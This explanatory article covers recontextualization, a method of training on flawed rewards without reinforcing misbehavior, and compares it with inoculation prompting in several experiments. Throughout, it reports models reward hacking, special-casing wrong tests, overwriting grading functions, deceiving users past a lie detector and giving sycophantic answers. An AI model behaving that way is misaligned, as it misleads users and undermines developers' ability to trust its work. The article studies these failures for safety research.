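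The most similar experiment is in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), which distills one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models into an existing model with seven billion weights. The student starts from its old weights, like the student that relearned quickly in the oracle experiment. But the test then fine-tunes it on grade-school math, so it measures whether the forgetting lasts through ordinary further training, not whether it withstands a deliberate attack.

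## How to train on a flawed reward without teaching misbehavior

Recontextualization keeps the flawed reward but changes the training prompts. The model answers under one prompt and is then trained as if it had answered under another that was more permissive of misbehavior. In Team Shard's experiments, this usually reduced the misbehavior that the reward encouraged. In one experiment, part of the benefit came from a side effect of the training algorithm. The models also generally became worse at following instructions.

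### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behavior that meets an objective as written but not as the designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

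Rewards for language models have similar loopholes. Human raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so a reward learned from their ratings can favor flattery. Automatic tests can reward code that works only on the tested cases.

A flawed reward can be hard to correct even when developers know the flaw. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a post that also thanks Woodworth for his support throughout the research. Relabeling data is expensive, and new ratings would probably contain the same bias towards flattery. Unit tests will always reward passing tests over writing good code. A developer may also have only a vague worry, such as "overfitting to the evaluation criteria", which is enough to write a prompt but not to correct a reward.

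### The procedure

The developer first picks a misbehavior that the reward might encourage, then repeats these steps throughout training:

1. **Generate.** The model answers a set of prompts, either unchanged or with an added instruction against the misbehavior.
2. **Score.** The usual reward function scores the answers.
3. **Swap the prompt and update.** The developer replaces each data-generation prompt with a training prompt that is more permissive, and updates the model as if it had answered that one.

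If the data-generation prompt discourages the misbehavior, the training prompt can be neutral. It only has to be the more permissive of the two.

Suppose a client asks a model how a project is going, and the project is two weeks late. The developer has added "be honest to the user" to the prompt, but the model still answers that things are going fairly smoothly. The flawed reward gives this answer a high score because it is reassuring. The developer then replaces the honesty instruction with "lie to the user" and updates the weights so that the same answer becomes more likely after the new prompt. The updated model answers the next batch of questions with the honesty instruction back in place. Training has still reinforced a misleading answer, but as a response to a request for a lie.

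If the model had admitted the delay and scored well, the update would have made it more likely to tell the truth even when told to lie. Azarbal and colleagues think the method works because good answers teach the model to resist misbehavior that the prompt allows, and training never reinforces bad answers as responses to a request for good behavior. They also suggest that the answers may carry subtle traces of the stricter prompt, which would teach the model to act as if that prompt were present.

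### What happens when the prompts are reversed

Azarbal and Gillioz tested the opposite contrast in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write code for problems whose visible tests included a wrong one. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the wrong ones, and it did so in 28 percent of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, removed every hack and inspected the rest by hand, which left 146 examples.

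They then trained the model on these honest answers without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. The model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they kept the prompt in the training data, hacking fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these passages, said it intended to pass them in 32 percent, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 percent. Training without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests when nobody had told it to, and in this case that outweighed the effect of the honest final answers.

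The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, but training with the original prompt reduced it more. Several readers suggested training on the code without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. Until someone runs it, the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The researchers saw the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

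### Context distillation and inoculation prompting

Context distillation adds a helpful instruction while the model generates answers and removes it for training, so that the model learns to behave as if the instruction were always there. Azarbal and colleagues describe recontextualization as a more general form of context distillation, because it allows any change of prompt between generation and training.

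In inoculation prompting, developers request the unwanted behavior in the training prompts and drop the request afterwards. Tan and colleagues, who named the method, trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, training put less pressure on it to do so in general.

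| Method | Prompt during generation | Prompt during the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Neutral | The same |
| Context distillation | Contains a helpful instruction | Instruction removed |
| Inoculation prompting on existing data | None, because the answers already exist | Requests the misbehavior |
| Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning | Permits or requests the misbehavior | The same |
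| Recontextualization | Neutral or discourages the misbehavior | More permissive |

Generating responses with an honesty instruction and then training on them with a neutral prompt is context distillation with a reward added. Only the versions whose training prompt encourages misbehavior also draw on inoculation prompting.

### Gameable criteria and a wrong test

The first experiment used School of Reward Hacks, a dataset in which users request a task and say how they will grade it, for example by counting keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and a language model judge chose the one that scored best on the gameable criterion. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the chosen answers.

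Hacking increased when the same prompt was used for generation and training, whether that prompt was neutral, encouraged exploits or discouraged them. The best pairing discouraged exploits during generation and encouraged them during training. It lowered the average hack score by 0.34 on a 0-to-10 scale, while answer quality stayed at about 9.2. The reverse pairing raised the hack score by 1.3 to 1.85 points, depending on the prompt used for testing.

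The drop of 0.34 is small, but selecting the most exploitative of 50 answers still left the model less exploitative than before. A general instruction to overfit to the criteria worked better than one describing the exact cheat, so Azarbal and colleagues conclude that developers may not have to predict every loophole. Instructions irrelevant to the exploit didn't help.

The second experiment used simple Python problems with three visible tests each, the first of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of visible tests passed, so the highest-scoring code had to satisfy the wrong test. The team again sampled several answers from GPT-4.1-mini and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. After standard training, up to about 33 percent of the model's answers were hacks. When the team instead generated answers with an instruction to write general solutions, then trained on them with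 an instruction to do anything to pass, about 11 percent of the trained model's answers were hacks and over 53 percent were correct.

Recontextualization also improved the model when the team sampled only one answer per problem, so the reward played no part in selecting answers. Some of the gain must therefore come from the stricter prompt producing better answers, rather than from protection against the reward. Both experiments put much less pressure on the model than a long reinforcement-learning run would.

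### A lie detector that misses lies

The third experiment used full reinforcement learning and a reward that favored successful deception. The team started with pairs of emails, one truthful and one deceptive, and trained a simple classifier to detect lies from a model's internal activity. The classifier caught 70 percent of the lies. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful email 1 and a detected lie −1. The team then trained a reward model to prefer the higher-scoring email in each pair, which was the lie in about 30 percent of pairs.

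The team then trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this reward for about 300 steps. Standard training raised its deception rate by as much as 48.6 percentage points, while recontextualization from an honest to a neutral prompt lowered it by 1.7 points. The recontextualized models also scored highest on a corrected reward that gave every deceptive answer zero. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model could also prevent deception, but it held back useful learning.

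These results came with a complication that the team found later. The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their scores. To keep any one update from going too far, GRPO limits the influence of each token through this expression:

min[*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*]

- *A* is the advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below.
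- *r* is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability when the model generated it.
- ε is a small number, often 0.2, so that clip keeps *r* between 0.8 and 1.2.

Normally *r* starts at 1 because the weights haven't changed yet. In the team's first version, the top of the fraction used the training prompt and the bottom used the data-generation prompt, so *r* could be far from 1 before any learning. Suppose a deceptive word has a probability of 0.1 after the data-generation prompt "be honest" and 0.3 after the training prompt "lie to the user", so *r* = 3. If the answer scored well and *A* = 1, the expression is min(3, 1.2) = 1.2. A small change in the weights leaves this value at 1.2, so the word contributes nothing to the update.

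Many answers dropped out of training in this way, which limited how much the model could learn from the bad reward. Azarbal and colleagues call this a regularizing effect. They got comparable results when they imposed the same pattern of ratios on standard training, or recontextualized with random prompts. The large gap in deception is therefore weak evidence that the meaning of the prompts protected the model, although the team reports that meaning still played some part. They now recommend not correcting for the change of prompt in the ratio, so that the training prompt appears in both halves of the fraction and *r* starts at 1 again.

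Recontextualization was also a disadvantage when the reward was good. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, both kinds of training reduced deception, but standard training did better:

| Training | Deception rate | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, neutral prompt | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualized, neutral to lie | 6.0% | 1.71 |

The difference in deception is modest given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The loss of reward is clearer.

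### Sycophancy and the cost to instruction following

In the fourth experiment, the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to be an assistant. After briefly fine-tuning it, they ran three rounds of expert iteration, in which the model generates answers and is then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones. The reward rose with both quality and sycophancy. Half of the prompts invited sycophancy, and the rest were ordinary requests.

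All the recontextualized versions balanced quality and honesty better than standard training. The version that used a prompt discouraging sycophancy during generation and a neutral prompt during training kept quality at about 8.7 out of 10 while reducing sycophancy. As in the lie-detector experiment, context distillation with a reward was enough for a good result.

The same model became a little worse at following exact instructions. IFEval checks requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit, while AlpacaEval compares the general quality of answers.

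| Prompts (generation → training) | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral → neutral | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Discourage sycophancy → neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Discourage sycophancy → encourage it | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral → encourage sycophancy | 55.5 | 29.3 |

A method that trains a model on answers that don't fit their prompts can be expected to weaken instruction-following somewhat. At the start of the lie-detector experiment, only about a quarter of the model's answers were deceptive, yet recontextualization could pair all of them with the instruction "lie to the user." The model could learn from this to ignore instructions. The decline was largest in that experiment, where IFEval accuracy started at 0.68 and fell to about 0.65 in the best standard runs but to about 0.51 in the worst recontextualized one. With the 95 percent detector, the team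 found no such difference between standard and recontextualized training.

### Objections and replies

One commenter on the team's post argued that, given the result with the stronger detector, developers shouldn't use recontextualization unless they are sure that training will teach the unwanted trait, because otherwise it has drawbacks and no benefit. The team replied that they had never claimed it had no drawbacks, only that it allowed more useful learning than a penalty strong enough to stop the gaming. This reply addresses a narrower point than the commenter's, since developers usually don't know how good the reward is.

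The commenter also proposed using a lightweight classifier to recontextualize only the risky examples. The researchers liked this but noted that if a reward can't detect a misbehavior reliably, a classifier may not either. A very low threshold for flagging examples would help, but it would mean changing most of the prompts anyway.

Another reader suspected that the model was just learning when it could get away with misbehavior, and would behave badly again if a prompt invited it. Azarbal pointed to tests with such prompts, where recontextualization produced its largest relative improvement. In the coding experiment, a model told to do anything to pass hacked more than 60 percent of the time after standard training and less than 35 percent of the time after recontextualization.

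A third reader asked why training with "lie to the user" at both stages did so badly when it resembles inoculation prompting. Azarbal replied that the prompt makes lies more common in the training data, which offsets the benefit of having an excuse for them.

The most serious objection is that recontextualization may train on hacks that its permissive prompt does not suggest. In ordinary inoculation during reinforcement learning, a hack probably occurs because the prompt invited it, so the update can strengthen the link between that prompt and the hack. In recontextualization, the model hacks without being invited to. If the training prompt does not suggest that kind of hack, the update may strengthen a general tendency to hack instead. Azarbal at first asked how the update could differ when it contains no record of the original prompt, but after hearing the argument in more detail, accepted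 it as a clear account of how inoculation might do better. An experiment could test the argument by comparing the two methods on hacks that the training prompt does and does not describe.

### The changing set of experiments

The experiments listed in the paper's abstract have changed over time. MATS's page for the paper has the earlier list, and the ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 abstracts have later ones.

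| Experiment | Earlier abstract | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameable evaluation criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code with incorrect tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lying to users | Yes | No | No |
| Sycophancy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overwriting evaluation functions | No | Yes | Yes |

In the added experiment, a model can replace the function that grades its code instead of writing correct code. According to the abstracts, recontextualization prevented models from learning to do this.

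### Use by developers and later research

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). No developer appears to have reported using recontextualization, and most of the 2026 follow-up research is also about inoculation.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows a benefit and a drawback of inoculation in reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost 100 percent of the time when the prompt invited them to, and almost never after the researchers removed the invitation. But a model that hacks throughout training gets little practice at the real task. Recontextualization avoids this by generating answers under a stricter prompt.

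Inoculated models can also misbehave again when a user types something like the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact training prompt 11.6 percent of the time after training on data closer to its own answers, and 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's answers. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented token that users cannot type. On their main tasks, typing the English prompt then led to misaligned answers at most 8 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 32 percent with a standard form of inoculation. Their method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

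Recontextualization could have the same weakness, since it also trains on permissive prompts, but the team's results suggest it does not. When told to lie, the Llama model deceived about 88 percent of the time before training, 97 percent after standard training and 80 percent after recontextualization. Those tests covered only the misbehavior the team had targeted, whereas the inoculation studies tested for misalignment in general.

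Other results make it less certain that the wording of the prompts is what helps. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven inoculation setups and found that changing the prompt between training and testing can distort the results, because a model may tie what it learned to the prompt it saw in training. Azarbal has said that irrelevant prompts had similar effects in a couple of recontextualization settings. Realistic misbehavior may also be harder to prevent than the simple kinds in these experiments. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026) tested several inoculation prompts on a dataset of realistic reward hacks, and none cleanly reduced the resulting misalignment.

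*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes another method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks under a task-specific prompt while keeping its answers under the default prompt close to the original model's. Under the training prompt, the hacking rate was 49.8 percent with ordinary GRPO and almost zero with this constraint added, which also preserved most of the gain in accuracy. Comparing this method with recontextualization on the same tasks would show whether swapping prompts adds anything to the simpler constraint.
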